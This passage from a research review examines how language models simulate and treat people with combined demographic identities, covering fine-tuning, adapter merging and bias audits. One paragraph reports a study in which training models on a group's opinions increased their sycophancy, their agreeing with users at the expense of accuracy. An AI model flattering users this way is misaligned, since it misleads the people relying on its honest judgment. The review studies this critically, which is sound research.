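Some of the new combinations also overlapped almost entirely with a training group. The survey includes 236 Malays, of whom 227 are Muslim, so the test group "Malay Muslim" contains almost the same people as the training group "Malay". Similarly, 109 of the 111 Hindus are Indian and 517 of the 525 Buddhists are Chinese. Six of the eight test groups that pair ethnicity with religion make up at least 94% of a single training group. The models' accuracy for the other two, Chinese Catholics and Indian Muslims, was 65.7% and 64.4%, close to the average of 64.7% for all eight.

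The 30-member minimum excluded the combinations that would have tested composition best. The survey included only 8 Chinese Muslims, 10 Indians with no religion and 15 Indian Protestants, who are Singapore's nearest equivalents to Black Republicans.

Small groups also make the correct answers less certain. Tan and colleagues checked for this by comparing each group's size with its most common answer's lead over the next, and found no relationship. But the same lead is less reliable in a smaller group. Among 36 Indian Muslims, a lead of 10 percentage points is about four people.

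### Whether training widened the gap between groups

Tan and colleagues also measured the size of the errors as a fraction of each question's scale. For example, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicting 7 when the group's most common answer is 10 is an error of 3/9, or 0.33. Training reduced the average error from 0.269 to 0.173.

They then compared the groups that each model handled best and worst, dividing the difference between the two by the larger figure. The gap in accuracy shrank from 0.240 to 0.179, while the gap in error grew from 0.280 to 0.336. They warn that fine-tuning can worsen disparities that accuracy alone does not show.

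The direction of both changes depends heavily on the division. Suppose two groups' errors fall from 0.30 and 0.24 to 0.20 and 0.14. The difference stays at 0.06, but the relative gap rises from 20% to 30% because the errors are smaller. The next table shows the plain difference between the best and worst group in each part of the test, calculated from Tan and colleagues' results for individual groups, averaged over the seven models.

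| Groups | Accuracy gap, before and after | Error gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Age and ethnicity | 10.8 → 12.5 points | 0.081 → 0.070 |
| Age and religion | 10.3 → 12.6 points | 0.107 → 0.078 |
| Ethnicity and religion | 6.1 → 4.9 points | 0.043 → 0.034 |

Without the division, the gap in error shrank in all three parts and the gap in accuracy grew in two. A relative gap is a suitable measure of whether groups improved in proportion, but it does not show that any group was left further from an accurate portrayal. The concern about unequal benefits still has some support. Malays aged 55 to 64 began with the second-lowest accuracy of the 13 groups defined by age and ethnicity, gained the least and ended with the lowest, at 55.2%.

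### Learning from online communities

Group values can come from online communities as well as survey groups. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) uses Reddit, a website where users post and vote in thousands of forums on particular subjects. It contains 12,149 examples from 6,919 communities. Each example has a profile of the community, a post, about four replies, and an estimate of how the community's votes were divided among the replies. The estimate is necessary because Reddit publishes only the difference between votes for and against a reply.

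Existing models were poor at predicting these votes. The best of the 17 that Lin and Wei tested, DeepSeek-V3, picked the preferred reply 40.3% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Lin and Wei then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the communities' preferences and tested it on SocioBench, a set of survey questions with real individuals' answers. The trained model predicted these answers better than the prompting methods they compared it with.

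To study how identities combine, Lin and Wei gave the model profiles with one attribute, such as a person's religion or social status, and profiles that combined all the attributes. The combined profile generally predicted people's answers more accurately than any single attribute. Its predictions matched those from each single-attribute profile less than half the time. They call this synergy and infer that the simulated individual "negotiates a unique stance amidst conflicting influences".

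A model that used only one identity per question could produce the same pattern. For example, a survey might have ten questions each on family, government and technology. Given a profile with only religion, the model answers 7 of the family questions correctly and 3 on each other subject, for a total of 13 out of 30. It scores the same with only class or only age, but does best on government and technology respectively. If the model, given the combined profile, copies its religion-only answers on family, its class-only answers on government and its age-only answers on technology, it gets 21 right. It then does better than with any single-identity profile and copies its answers from each on only a third of the questions, even though it never uses two identities at once.

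Lin and Wei's other results suggest that something like this context rule may be happening. They found that religion was especially useful for predicting views on citizenship, and status for predicting views on the role of government. Their experiment counts against the idea that one identity dominates the whole survey, but it cannot distinguish addition from a collapse onto different identities for different questions.

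We would also expect low agreement when predictions are often wrong. Suppose predictions from two profiles are correct on 40% and 35% of questions with five options, and their errors are unrelated. Both predictions will be correct 14% of the time and will be the same wrong answer about 10% of the time, so they will match on only about 24% of questions. Lin and Wei did not run the same comparison with the untrained model, so we also don't know whether training on communities changed how the model combined identities.

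### Adding parts that were trained separately

A developer could also train one component per group and combine them afterwards. To represent older Malay women, the developer would then need components for older people, Malay people and women instead of a dataset about older Malay women. Developers can choose from three main kinds of component.

**Low-rank adapters** are compact corrections to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If a layer's weights form a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapter replaces W with W + BA, where B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. W has 16.8 million numbers and the adapter has 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Tan and colleagues trained their models with adapters of this size.

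**Task vectors** are the differences between a model's weights after fine-tuning and before it. If t(A) and t(B) are the vectors from training on two groups, the combined model is

weights = original weights + a × t(A) + b × t(B)

where a and b set the strength of each.

**Activation vectors** change the numbers that a network computes while it processes a text, without changing its weights. *On the Limitations of Steering in Language Model Alignment* (Niranjan, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025) describes the method. A researcher records these numbers for contrasting inputs, such as "love" and "hate", subtracts one set from the other, and adds a multiple of the difference to the network's numbers while the model is writing.

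The idea of adding a vector for each identity predates today's chatbots. *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings* (2020) represented the way a person uses a word as the sum of a vector for the word and one each for the speaker's gender, location, religion and age. Nineteen demographic vectors covered every combination. Because the method simply added these vectors, it could not represent a usage specific to one combination, such as young Christian women.

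The task vector coefficients a and b can be set to resemble the rules for combining opinion shifts. Setting both to 1 resembles addition, setting both to 0.5 resembles averaging, and setting one to 1 and the other to 0 is dominance. However, adding weights does not guarantee that opinions add. When both weight changes are small, their joint effect on the model's score for each answer is close to the sum of their separate effects. These scores are logarithms of relative odds, so the result is approximately addition on the log-odds scale. Larger changes interfere with each other in ways that depend on the network rather than on the people it is meant to represent, so a merged model could show an interaction effect that the real group lacks or miss one that the group has.

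Adding two groups' vectors also risks double counting. Each vector includes what the model would learn from any group's answers, such as the survey's format and the country's usual opinions. The sum counts this shared part twice, just as adding two groups' percentages counts the population's percentage twice. The equivalent correction would be to train another vector on the whole population's answers and subtract it once.

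*Geometry of Values* (2026) describes a different method of removing a shared part. The researchers wrote 12,000 dilemmas that set honesty, justice and autonomy against one another in pairs, and fine-tuned small Llama models to prefer one value over another. The trained models chose the intended value more than 98% of the time. But a vector t from such training mixes the preference with a general skill at following instructions. They therefore took a vector u for instruction-following and removed t's component in that direction:

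t′ = t − (t·u / u·u) × u

The remaining vector was specific enough to the preference that using it in task arithmetic produced a model with the opposite preference. This is good evidence that developers can isolate and reverse a preference between two values. It is weaker evidence about combining the outlooks of several groups, because each outlook involves hundreds of opinions and the experiment reversed one preference rather than adding two.

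Most other work on combining vectors also concerns values or tasks. *Adaptive Helpfulness–Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trains separate models to be helpful and harmless, then merges the resulting vectors in proportions the user chooses. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) studied control over several values at once in ten models and found that some values are easier to steer than others. In *Steering Geometry* (2026), activation vectors for compatible values point in similar directions, while those for conflicting values have low or negative similarity, as a standard psychological theory of values predicts. Adding two vectors that point in similar directions could exaggerate what they have in common.

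*On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* deals more directly with social groups. It merges vectors trained on separate subgroups and finds that this can help control how fairly a classifier treats them. But the classifiers perform tasks such as detecting hate speech, and a system can make equally few mistakes about two groups without modeling the beliefs of people who belong to both.

Steering can badly mishandle identities, as a small experiment by Niranjan and colleagues shows. They steered GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, toward impartial and nonpartisan language in a story about an election between Kwame Matthews, an atheist African American man, and Lucy Fen Xiu, a Buddhist woman from East Asia. The steered text described Matthews as a Black student who had become the first Asian-American woman to be president of the university. This is one output from an old, weak model, and newer models would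 probably avoid such a crude error. The steering vectors represented impartiality rather than the characters' identities, which suggests that an intervention aimed at one quality can disturb others.

### Answers that belong together

People's opinions on different questions are often related, and a model can match a group's answers to each question without reproducing these relationships. If people who support one policy usually oppose another, a simulated population should show the same pattern.

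In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared ten adapters from OpinionGPT, a set built for Microsoft's small phi-3 model, with persona prompts for the same groups. Each adapter was trained on Reddit posts by one group, such as Germans, women or conservatives. The researchers used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and simulated 500 answers to each. For eight of the ten groups, the adapters came closer to people's real answers on individual questions than the prompts did.

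The researchers then calculated each group's average answer to every question with an ordered scale. For each pair of questions, they measured whether groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other. Finally, they rated how well the pattern of these correlations in the simulations matched the pattern among people, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Source of answers | Match between pairs of questions | Match between pairs of topics |
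|---|---|---|
| Group adapters | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Two random halves of the real survey | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Neither method came close to the human pattern, and the adapters did worse than the persona prompts, although they did better on single questions. Williams and colleagues suggest that separately trained adapters diverge, while persona prompts all use the same model. This explanation is plausible, but the adapters also learned from Reddit, whose users are young and mostly write in English, and the comparison can't separate the two causes. Each correlation is also calculated from only ten group averages, so a few badly simulated groups could distort it considerably.

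The finding matters for merging because adding the vectors for different groups relies on the assumption that they represent changes from the same starting point. If the "women" and "German" adapters have drifted differently, their sum contains both drifts. Williams and colleagues tested only single groups, so the effect on a merged adapter for German women is unknown.

### Merged adapters and the people they represent

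Merging adapters might be objectionable even if the result is accurate. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, discuss adapters that supply dialogue for characters in video games. They suppose that being old and being poor might together produce a wariness of authority that neither produces alone. A developer could merge an "elderly" adapter with a "working class" one and hope that this wariness emerges. Peter and Devlin doubt that it reliably would, and worry that if the method seemed to work, developers would have a reason not to consult elderly working-class people at all.

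One proposal is for communities to train and own their adapters. A community could license its adapter to game companies, refuse a storyline it disliked, or withdraw permission later. Subgroups could leave and make their own adapters, and a group could choose not to be portrayed. The proposal's supporters are concerned about power as well as accuracy, so a merged adapter that matched survey results perfectly would address only part of their concern.

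The main reply is that nobody can collect data for every combination of groups. Most seven-attribute profiles in the Pew surveys, for example, have no respondents. Tan and colleagues argue similarly that composition could spare developers from gathering preference data for every conceivable intersectional identity.

This reply is strong for profiles with many attributes but weak for Peter and Devlin's own example, elderly working-class people, who are numerous and easy to find. A developer who merges two adapters to avoid asking them is saving money rather than making up for a shortage of people to ask.

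For rarer groups, developers could use a merged adapter as a draft and ask some members to correct or reject it. Twenty people are too few to measure a group's opinions accurately, but they can recognize an insulting portrayal. They could not speak for everyone in the group, and a community that owned its adapter would have the same problem. The amount of participation needed also depends on the use. A game character attributes invented statements to a group, whereas a statistical estimate with a stated margin of error is a more limited claim.

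### Trained and prompted models compared

Tan and colleagues are optimistic, whereas Rennard and Xypolopoulos found a collapse in prompted models. Their experiments differ in nearly every important way, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

| | Rennard and Xypolopoulos | Tan and colleagues | Lin and Wei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on group preferences | None | Survey answers to the test questions | Reddit votes |
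| What the model predicts | A group's full distribution of answers | A group's commonest answer | An individual's answer |
| Comparison used to judge composition | Sum of two single-group errors against the better single error | The same models before training | Profiles with one attribute |

The choice of target alone could hide a model's collapse to a single identity. Suppose a population divides 50%, 30% and 20% among three answers, and belonging to either of two groups moves 4 points from the first answer to the second. If the two effects add, people in both groups would divide 42%, 38% and 20%. A model that used only one identity would predict 46%, 34% and 20%. That distribution is wrong, but the first answer is still the most common, so the model would get full marks in Tan and colleagues' test. If each membership moved 7 points, the real split would be 36%, 44% and 20%, and the collapsed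 model would choose the wrong answer. Typical opinion shifts in the Pew data are about this small, so many questions would not reveal whether a model had used both identities.

Training on full distributions would fix this problem but not the problem of repeated questions. Robbani reports that the SubPOP project, which fine-tunes models on the full distributions of groups' answers, predicts well within its own survey data but less well on other surveys. To explain this, Robbani suggests that if a model already represents how groups differ, fine-tuning may only reteach it those differences for particular questions.

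These results are consistent with the collapse finding, which concerns models that had not been fine-tuned on survey answers. Fine-tuning might eliminate collapse, or it might improve the estimates for single groups without reducing collapse. To find out, researchers could train a model only on the full distributions of single groups, withholding every combination of groups and half of the questions. They could then run four tests, covering single groups and combinations on both the training questions and the withheld ones.

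| | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single groups | Has the model learned the data? | Does it know the groups beyond these questions? |
| Combined groups | Can it combine what it has learned? | Can it combine identities in general? |

The researchers would compare the model's answers with three predictions: the whole population's distribution, each component group's distribution, and the sum of the component groups' shifts from the population. They should give most weight to questions on which these predictions differ clearly, and to combinations of groups with at least 300 respondents, even if this requires a special survey of rare groups. They would also need a control model trained on the same answers with the group labels shuffled. If the control scored as well as the main model, the improvement would have come from learning the questions.

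A model that had learned to add the groups' shifts would come closest to the summed shifts for combined groups, even on new questions. Changing "Buddhist" to "Muslim" in its prompt would move its answers by about the same amount whether or not the prompt mentioned age. A collapsed model would follow one component group and change its answers little in response to the second identity. A model that had learned only the usual answers would match the population and do poorly on new questions. Real interaction effects would be harder to detect, but researchers could add an artificial one to the training data for some combinations and see whether the model reproduced it or averaged it away.

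Without using a language model, anyone with the Singapore survey data can calculate how often the most common answer among the 50 training groups is right for the 48 test groups.

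## Audits of how models treat people with several identities

Researchers use audits to study how models answer people and make decisions about them, which is a different task from predicting what the members of a group would say. A typical audit keeps the task fixed, changes only the identity of the person involved, and compares the model's outputs.

### Representing a group and treating its members

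A model that perfectly predicts the survey answers of older Malay women could still give an older Malay woman a worse answer to a medical question than it gives a young Chinese man. The survey test doesn't measure the quality of the answers users receive. Accurate knowledge about a group can even lead to unequal treatment. For example, a model that has learned that a group has less schooling on average might simplify its explanations for every member, including those with doctorates.

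*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model on a group's opinions also changes its other behavior. The researchers used answers from Pew surveys to adapt four small models to each of 13 American groups, such as Democrats or people with low incomes. The most effective training method improved the models' match with every group's opinions, but widened the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups for politics, gender and marital status. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or honest judgment, also changed in different ways depending on the target group. The test prompts did not reveal the user's identity, so this isn't direct evidence of unequal treatment. But if a developer gave each group its own adapted model, some groups would get a model that agrees more readily with their mistakes.

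Other audits vary the user's identity. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that in some applications, two models changed their answers to over half the questions when the user was Black instead of White, or female instead of male. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), models never refused career advice to any of eight identity groups, but the warmth of the advice varied, which an audit that counted only refusals would have missed.

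Treating users differently can be fair. For example, a user's age can be a good reason to change medical advice. An audit can measure differences in treatment, but somebody has to decide which ones are acceptable.

### Which groups three models favor

Sainath (2026), in *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies*, tested how models choose which of two groups should benefit from a policy. The 15 groups were "people in general", men, women, four racial groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans) and the eight combinations of race and gender. Each prompt gave the model two options, which offered the same improvement to different groups in one of eight policy areas, such as healthcare, housing or criminal justice. Sainath recorded the probability the model gave each option. Each model received 25,200 prompts, which used three wordings and presented the options in both orders. The three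 models, Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Llama-3.1, had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Sainath then fitted a number called a utility, U, to each group, so that the gap between two utilities predicts the model's choices:

P(group 1 preferred to group 2) = Φ[(U(1) − U(2)) / √2]

Here Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. A utility gap of 1 means that the model favors the group with the higher utility 76% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 92%. "People in general" is the baseline, with a utility of zero.

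All three models ranked White men lowest. Qwen and Llama ranked Black women highest, and Mistral ranked them just below the group described only as "Black". The models were asked who should benefit from a policy, so the order may partly reflect a judgment about need. It doesn't show that the models would reject a White man's job application, and Sainath notes that the prompts do not simulate real decisions.

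To test whether race and gender combine additively, Sainath calculated a residual for each combined group:

e = U(both) − [U(gender) + U(race) − U(baseline)]

In Qwen, the utility is −2.70 for White people and −2.53 for men. Adding the two gives a predicted utility of −5.23 for White men, but the measured value is −3.48, so the residual is 1.75. All 24 residuals (eight groups in three models) were positive, averaging 1.34 for groups of men and 0.61 for groups of women. Sainath had expected negative residuals for groups with several disadvantages, in line with Crenshaw's argument that combined discrimination can exceed the sum of its parts.

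Sainath concludes that the models compress utilities toward the middle, and that separate audits of race and gender would therefore exaggerate the widest gap. In Qwen, the gap between Black and White people is 2.98 and the gap between women and men is 2.19, which add up to 5.17. The measured gap between Black women and White men is 4.12, so separate audits would overstate it by 26%. They would overstate it by 37% in Llama and 40% in Mistral.

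### Testing the result without the baseline

The signs of the residuals are weak evidence because all eight of a model's residuals use the same baseline, the utility of "people in general". If that utility were one point higher relative to the other groups, every residual would be one point higher too. The baseline is unusually high, ranking above 11 of the other 14 groups in Qwen, 12 in Llama and all 14 in Mistral, perhaps because a policy for people in general would help everyone.

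The average utility of Qwen's eight combined groups, −0.96, is a more typical reference point. Using it as the baseline lowers the residual for White men to 0.79 and makes the residuals for all four groups of women slightly negative.

Comparing gaps avoids the problem because the baseline cancels out. The table shows the utility of women minus that of men, calculated from Sainath's results.

| Model | No race named | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
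|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.19 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.35 |
| Mistral | 1.07 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Llama | 1.15 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Race and gender interact in these utilities, whatever baseline we choose. If their effects simply added, the gap between women and men would be the same for every race, and all the numbers in a row would be equal. In Qwen, the gap is 0.76 among Black groups and 1.35 among White groups. By the formula, the model favors Black women over Black men 70% of the time and White women over White men 83% of the time.

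Naming a race at all has the larger effect, roughly halving the gender gap. Naming a gender changes the gap between Black and White people much less. In Qwen, this gap is 2.98 with no gender named, 2.76 among women and 3.35 among men. This resembles a partial collapse onto race, although persona-prompted models tended to underuse race.

The 26% to 40% overstatement doesn't depend on the baseline either, but it applies only to the widest gap. Between Black men and White women, the race and gender gaps have opposite signs. Combining the results of separate race and gender audits of Qwen would give a gap of 2.98 − 2.19 = 0.79, but the measured gap is 2.00. Separate audits would also understate this gap in Mistral and Llama, by about 40%. Single-attribute audits can therefore make a large gap look small, so Sainath's broader claim that they systematically overestimate gaps is wrong.

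Some of the compression could come from Sainath's correction for the models' bias toward the first option, which averaged the results from both orders. Averaging removes this bias completely only if the bias adds a fixed amount to the probability. In Mistral the bias averaged 29 percentage points, and the fitted preference for Black women over White men was 91%. The bias cannot add 29 points to a probability that high, so averaging probably understates the strongest preferences.

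Sainath also tested the base models, before instruction training, and found that they ranked the groups in nearly the same order, so the order seems to come from the original training text. The spread of utilities was 3.6 to 7.3 times larger after instruction training, meaning the preferences had become much stronger. The ranking partly held when Sainath replaced the labels with indirect descriptions, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.74. But one description of Black women mentioned "racial and gender-based barriers", which gives a model an explicit reason to favor them.

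Sainath found a direction inside the networks that separates women from men and correlates almost perfectly with the residuals (−0.95 to −0.97). The correlation is less informative than its size suggests, because the calculation used only eight groups and men's residuals were all larger than women's. Any measure that separates the sexes well would therefore produce a strong correlation.

### Empathy toward users with several identities

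In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Sabri and colleagues (2025) studied how models respond to users who describe themselves. They made 315 user descriptions by combining six age ranges, four genders and eight cultural regions, any of which could be left out. Each simulated user stated an identity and recounted one of 300 emotional experiences that real people had reported in an earlier survey. Four models named the emotion and, in a separate task, wrote a reply.

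An automatic scorer rated three aspects of each reply from 0 to 2. One aspect, exploration, was how far the reply asked about feelings and experiences the user had not mentioned. The researchers measured each attribute's effect when it was the only thing the user disclosed, and again averaged over combinations with other attributes. If the effects added, the two measurements would be equal. The table shows the change in exploration for three of the attributes.

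| Model | Confucian culture, alone → combined | Aged 55 or over, alone → combined | Female, alone → combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | −0.61 → −0.51 | −0.21 → +0.02 | +0.03 → +0.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.84 → −0.43 | −0.20 → −0.03 | −0.07 → +0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.71 → −0.46 | −0.18 → +0.02 | −0.17 → +0.01 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.23 → −0.42 | +0.33 → +0.03 | +0.23 → 0.00 |

Across all 18 attributes and four models, the effect on exploration reversed direction in 28 of 72 cases: 15 of 24 for age, 10 of 16 for gender, and 3 of 32 for culture. The count is approximate because a few rows of the published results are nearly identical, which suggests copying errors. Many of the reversed effects were close to zero. Still, culture kept more of its influence than age or gender did.

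Malik and colleagues describe effects as generally shrinking in combination, but Gemini is an exception. Seven of the eight cultures affected its exploration score more in combination than alone.

Their measurements have a baseline problem much like Sainath's. They measure the effect of a single attribute by comparing a user who states only that attribute with one who discloses nothing, so the result includes any effect of describing oneself at all. In Gemini, each of the ten ages and genders raised exploration by 0.17 to 0.34 when stated alone. Because all ten raised it, the increase probably has little to do with being a particular age or gender. Part of the apparent interaction between attributes may therefore come from whether users say anything about themselves.

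The reversals the researchers emphasize most are very small. When Llama named the emotion in a user's story, being male lowered the implied anger by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1 if it was the only attribute given, and raised it by 0.003 when combined with other attributes. For women, the effect changed from +0.007 alone to −0.006 in combination. All four models were also poor at the task. In less than a fifth of cases, they chose the same word as the person who had lived through the experience.

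The combined effects are averages, so they don't show how a model treats a particular group, such as older women from Confucian cultures. The study also included no judgments of the replies from such people. If a model asks them fewer questions, the score can't show whether this is neglect or adaptation to their preferences.

### Adding a second attribute to the same test

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, built a benchmark called ComFair from existing tests of bias. Most of the original items mention one attribute, and ComFair adds one or more others while keeping the event and the correct answer the same. In one item, a college counselor advises a man who is struggling with math and a woman who wants to major in it. One model correctly answered that the woman wanted to study a technical subject, but chose the man when the item described both people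 as Asian.

The benchmark has 479,066 such variations, and the researchers used it to test ten models. In the recognition task, a model decides whether a text is biased. In the selection task, it chooses the correct or less biased option. The table shows how often adding an attribute changed the result, averaged over the ten models.

| Attribute added | Recognition, right to wrong | Recognition, wrong to right | Selection, right to wrong |
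|---|---|---|---|
| Black, to items about gender | 21% | 35% | 1.8% |
| White, to items about gender | 21% | 23% | 2.3% |
| Female, to items about race | 11% | 23% | 1.4% |
| Male, to items about race | 14% | 20% | 1.7% |

Each percentage is a share of the answers that were originally right or originally wrong, not of all answers. Reversals were common in recognition and rare in selection. The percentages are averages across models, which differed widely. Adding "White" to recognition items about gender overturned 52% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct answers but none of Qwen3-8B's.

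Adding race corrected none of Qwen3-8B's errors either, and its overall score stayed at 0.891. A model that labeled every text as biased would behave the same way, so this stability isn't evidence of fairness.

Some of the reversals may also be reasonable. Zhang and colleagues assume that adding an attribute to a text does not change whether it is biased. But a sentence that repeats a familiar stereotype about women may no longer repeat a stereotype when it is about White women, and they would count a model as wrong for changing its label.

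A better control would show how many answers change after any edit. The researchers tried one by adding the word "standing" to selection items. Across five models, this changed the average score by −0.008, compared with +0.025 for "White" and +0.102 for "Black". However, GPT-5-mini's reported rise of 0.20 with "Black" would be impossible on the main selection items about gender, where it already scored 0.99 out of 1, so the control must have used different items. The researchers also did not repeat the control for recognition, where most of the reversals occurred.

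In ComFair, models also continue a text or reply in a conversation, and GPT-5.2 rates the results for bias from 0 to 100. Adding "White" to continuation prompts about gender made the text more biased for all ten models, by 1 to 11 points. Adding "Black" raised the score for six models and lowered it for four, but this result depends heavily on which model does the rating. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the same texts, and its published detailed scores cover six models. It found less bias after adding "Black" for all six, while GPT-5.2 had found more for four of them.

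### When addition looks like interaction

A reversed answer doesn't show that two attributes interact. Suppose a model labels a text as biased when its score passes 50, and mentioning race always adds 10 points. A text about gender that scored 45 will score 55 when race is mentioned, and its label will change. The effect of race is the same for every text, so there is no interaction. To detect an interaction, ComFair would need to compare four versions of each item: one with neither attribute, one with each attribute alone, and one with both.

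Rahul and colleagues identify a similar mistake in audits that measure how differently a model treats each group from a reference person. These audits count a group as intersectional if its difference is larger than that of either component group. For example, a model might rate women 3 points higher than the reference person on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add, a Muslim woman is 5 points from the reference person (the square root of 3² + 4²). That is further than either component group, so the audit reports an intersectional effect although none exists.

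They tested the usual method on 150 artificial datasets that contained no interactions, and it wrongly flagged an average of 66 of the 738 pairs of identities in each. It also misses real interactions when two identities push a model's answers in opposite directions. In their audit of invented Indian people, the usual method flagged 52 pairs per model and their additive test flagged 22, but both methods flagged only about nine of the same pairs.

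This criticism applies to *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), an audit of the explanations that models give to science and engineering students. The audit added gender, income, caste and disability to a student's description one at a time and concluded that their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Gaps also grow when separate penalties simply add up, so growing gaps are not enough to support this conclusion. Rahul and colleagues list the study among those that use the flawed criterion.

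*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found no significant compounding on any of eight measures of how models justify decisions. On six, the average disparity for combined identities was within 5% of the average for single identities. Two disparities in the same direction should add up to a larger one, so this result is closer to collapse than to addition. But it is based on only 35 comparisons involving combined identities, too few to rule out a moderate increase.

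Some interactions remain under the stricter test. In every model that Rahul and colleagues audited, the strongest was between gender identity and sexual orientation. A typical model rated queer transgender people 0.28 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than the two labels separately predicted. This difference weakened or disappeared in most models when the researchers reworded the prompts. When they changed only caste and class in otherwise identical descriptions, they found an interaction in 12 of 13 models. For example, the models rated poor working-class Dalits, whom others historically treated as "untouchable", as more conscientious than the separate labels predicted.

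Rahul and colleagues stress that their test measures interaction, not harm. If a hiring model takes 10 points from every woman and 10 from every Dalit applicant, a Dalit woman loses 20 points through two unfair penalties, but the interaction effect is zero.

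## Group labels compared with individual values and histories

Most of the methods described so far identify people by their groups. But members of a group disagree with one another, so even a perfect rule for combining affiliations would not let a model reliably predict an individual's views. Some researchers therefore use each person's own values or past answers instead.

### The ecological fallacy

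The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring a member's view from the group's. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) give an example in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. White annotators may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but a particular white annotator may not be.

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 60% of A and 40% of B consider a comment toxic. Each group differs from the population by 10 points, which is more than the typical opinion shift in the Pew data. But guessing that each person holds their group's majority view would still be wrong for 40% of people, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If we code the answers as 1 and 0, their variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01, so group membership explains 4% of the variance.

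The same label is much more useful for predicting a group's average.

| What we predict | Expected squared error without the label | With the label | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's answer | 0.25 | 0.24 | 4% |
| The average answer of 100 members of one group | 0.0124 | 0.0024 | 81% |

Averaging the views of 100 members of each group mostly cancels out disagreements within the groups but preserves the difference between them. A label can therefore be very useful for predicting a group's average view even when it is of little use for predicting one member's.

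### How much group labels explain

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) used regression to separate the effect of a text from the effect of its reader in ten datasets of people's judgments, such as whether a post is toxic or ironic. They report that readers' recorded characteristics, which were mostly demographic but sometimes included attitudes, explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variance, although their table also lists a dataset at 0.5%. The figure was 72% for votes in the 2012 American presidential election, but that regression also included attitudes and behavior, so demographic labels alone would presumably explain less.

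Their regression gave each characteristic one effect across all texts and left out interactions between characteristics. If older readers are harsher on swearing and younger readers are harsher on sexist jokes, for example, the average effect of age could be zero even though age matters for both. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids assuming one effect across all texts by studying how people's judgments of the same text vary. In three datasets, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of this variation. Two people from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two people from different groups. Combinations of attributes could explain more of the variation.

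They also tested whether demographic profiles help language models predict judgments of offensiveness. The profiles made almost no difference to predictions of individual judgments. The prompted models' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive cases, went from 0.587 to 0.588 when the models also reasoned about the profile. The profiles helped more clearly with predictions of group averages, as the example above suggests they would.

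The largest benefit was for the average of all annotators, where the squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128. This is harder to explain, because estimating the average of a varied crowd doesn't require knowing each annotator's group. The models' use of yes-or-no answers may explain this. A model given only the text may produce the same answer for every annotator, which makes its estimated average 0% or 100%. Any set of varied profiles could spread out its answers and bring the average closer to the truth, even if the profiles belonged to other people.

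*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) supports this suspicion with an experiment on simulated survey respondents. The researchers gave models eight of a real person's survey answers and asked them to predict other answers from the same person. Adding the person's demographic record barely improved predictions for individuals. It did improve the open models' estimates for the whole population, but most of this gain remained when the researchers replaced the record with an unrelated census record or an invented persona. The person's own record was necessary only for comparisons between groups.

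### When a combination of labels identifies one person

Training could in principle teach a model how groups differ. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this in 2023 using toxicity ratings of online comments from 5,002 people. They took a baseline model with a separate component for each annotator and added components for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled the annotators among the groups. Adding the real groups did not significantly improve on the baseline or on the shuffled groups. For women, the scores were 62.2 for the baseline, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups.

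That result shows only that labels add little to a record of someone's behavior, since the baseline had already learned from about 17 ratings by each person. The researchers also used one attribute at a time and acknowledged that groups that combine attributes might work better.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 147,297 judgments by 2,614 people across five tasks. Some versions of the model received only the text, some also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and some received an identification number.

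When the test used new texts but annotators seen in training, the four attributes improved on the text-only baseline, and the annotator's identification number helped much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. When the annotators were new, the attributes helped very little on any task.

The difference between the two tests came mainly from people with rare combinations of attributes. The gains were largest for people whose combination was unique and negligible for people whose combination was common. If only one annotator is a nonbinary white person aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree, that description identifies the annotator, and the model can learn that person's habits from it. In research on intersectional groups, a model can therefore seem to benefit from detailed combinations of identities when it has only memorized individuals, and testing it on new people reveals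 this.

Orlikowski and colleagues also raise the possibility that people with rare combinations have had distinctive experiences that affect their judgments. Their test cannot rule this out, because the model had no other examples of such people to learn from. For the safety task, the model also learned from only 86 annotators before the researchers tested it on new ones, which is very few for learning how four attributes affect judgments. The sentiment task had 1,036 annotators and still showed almost no gain, so the shortage of people is probably not the whole explanation.

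### Value profiles

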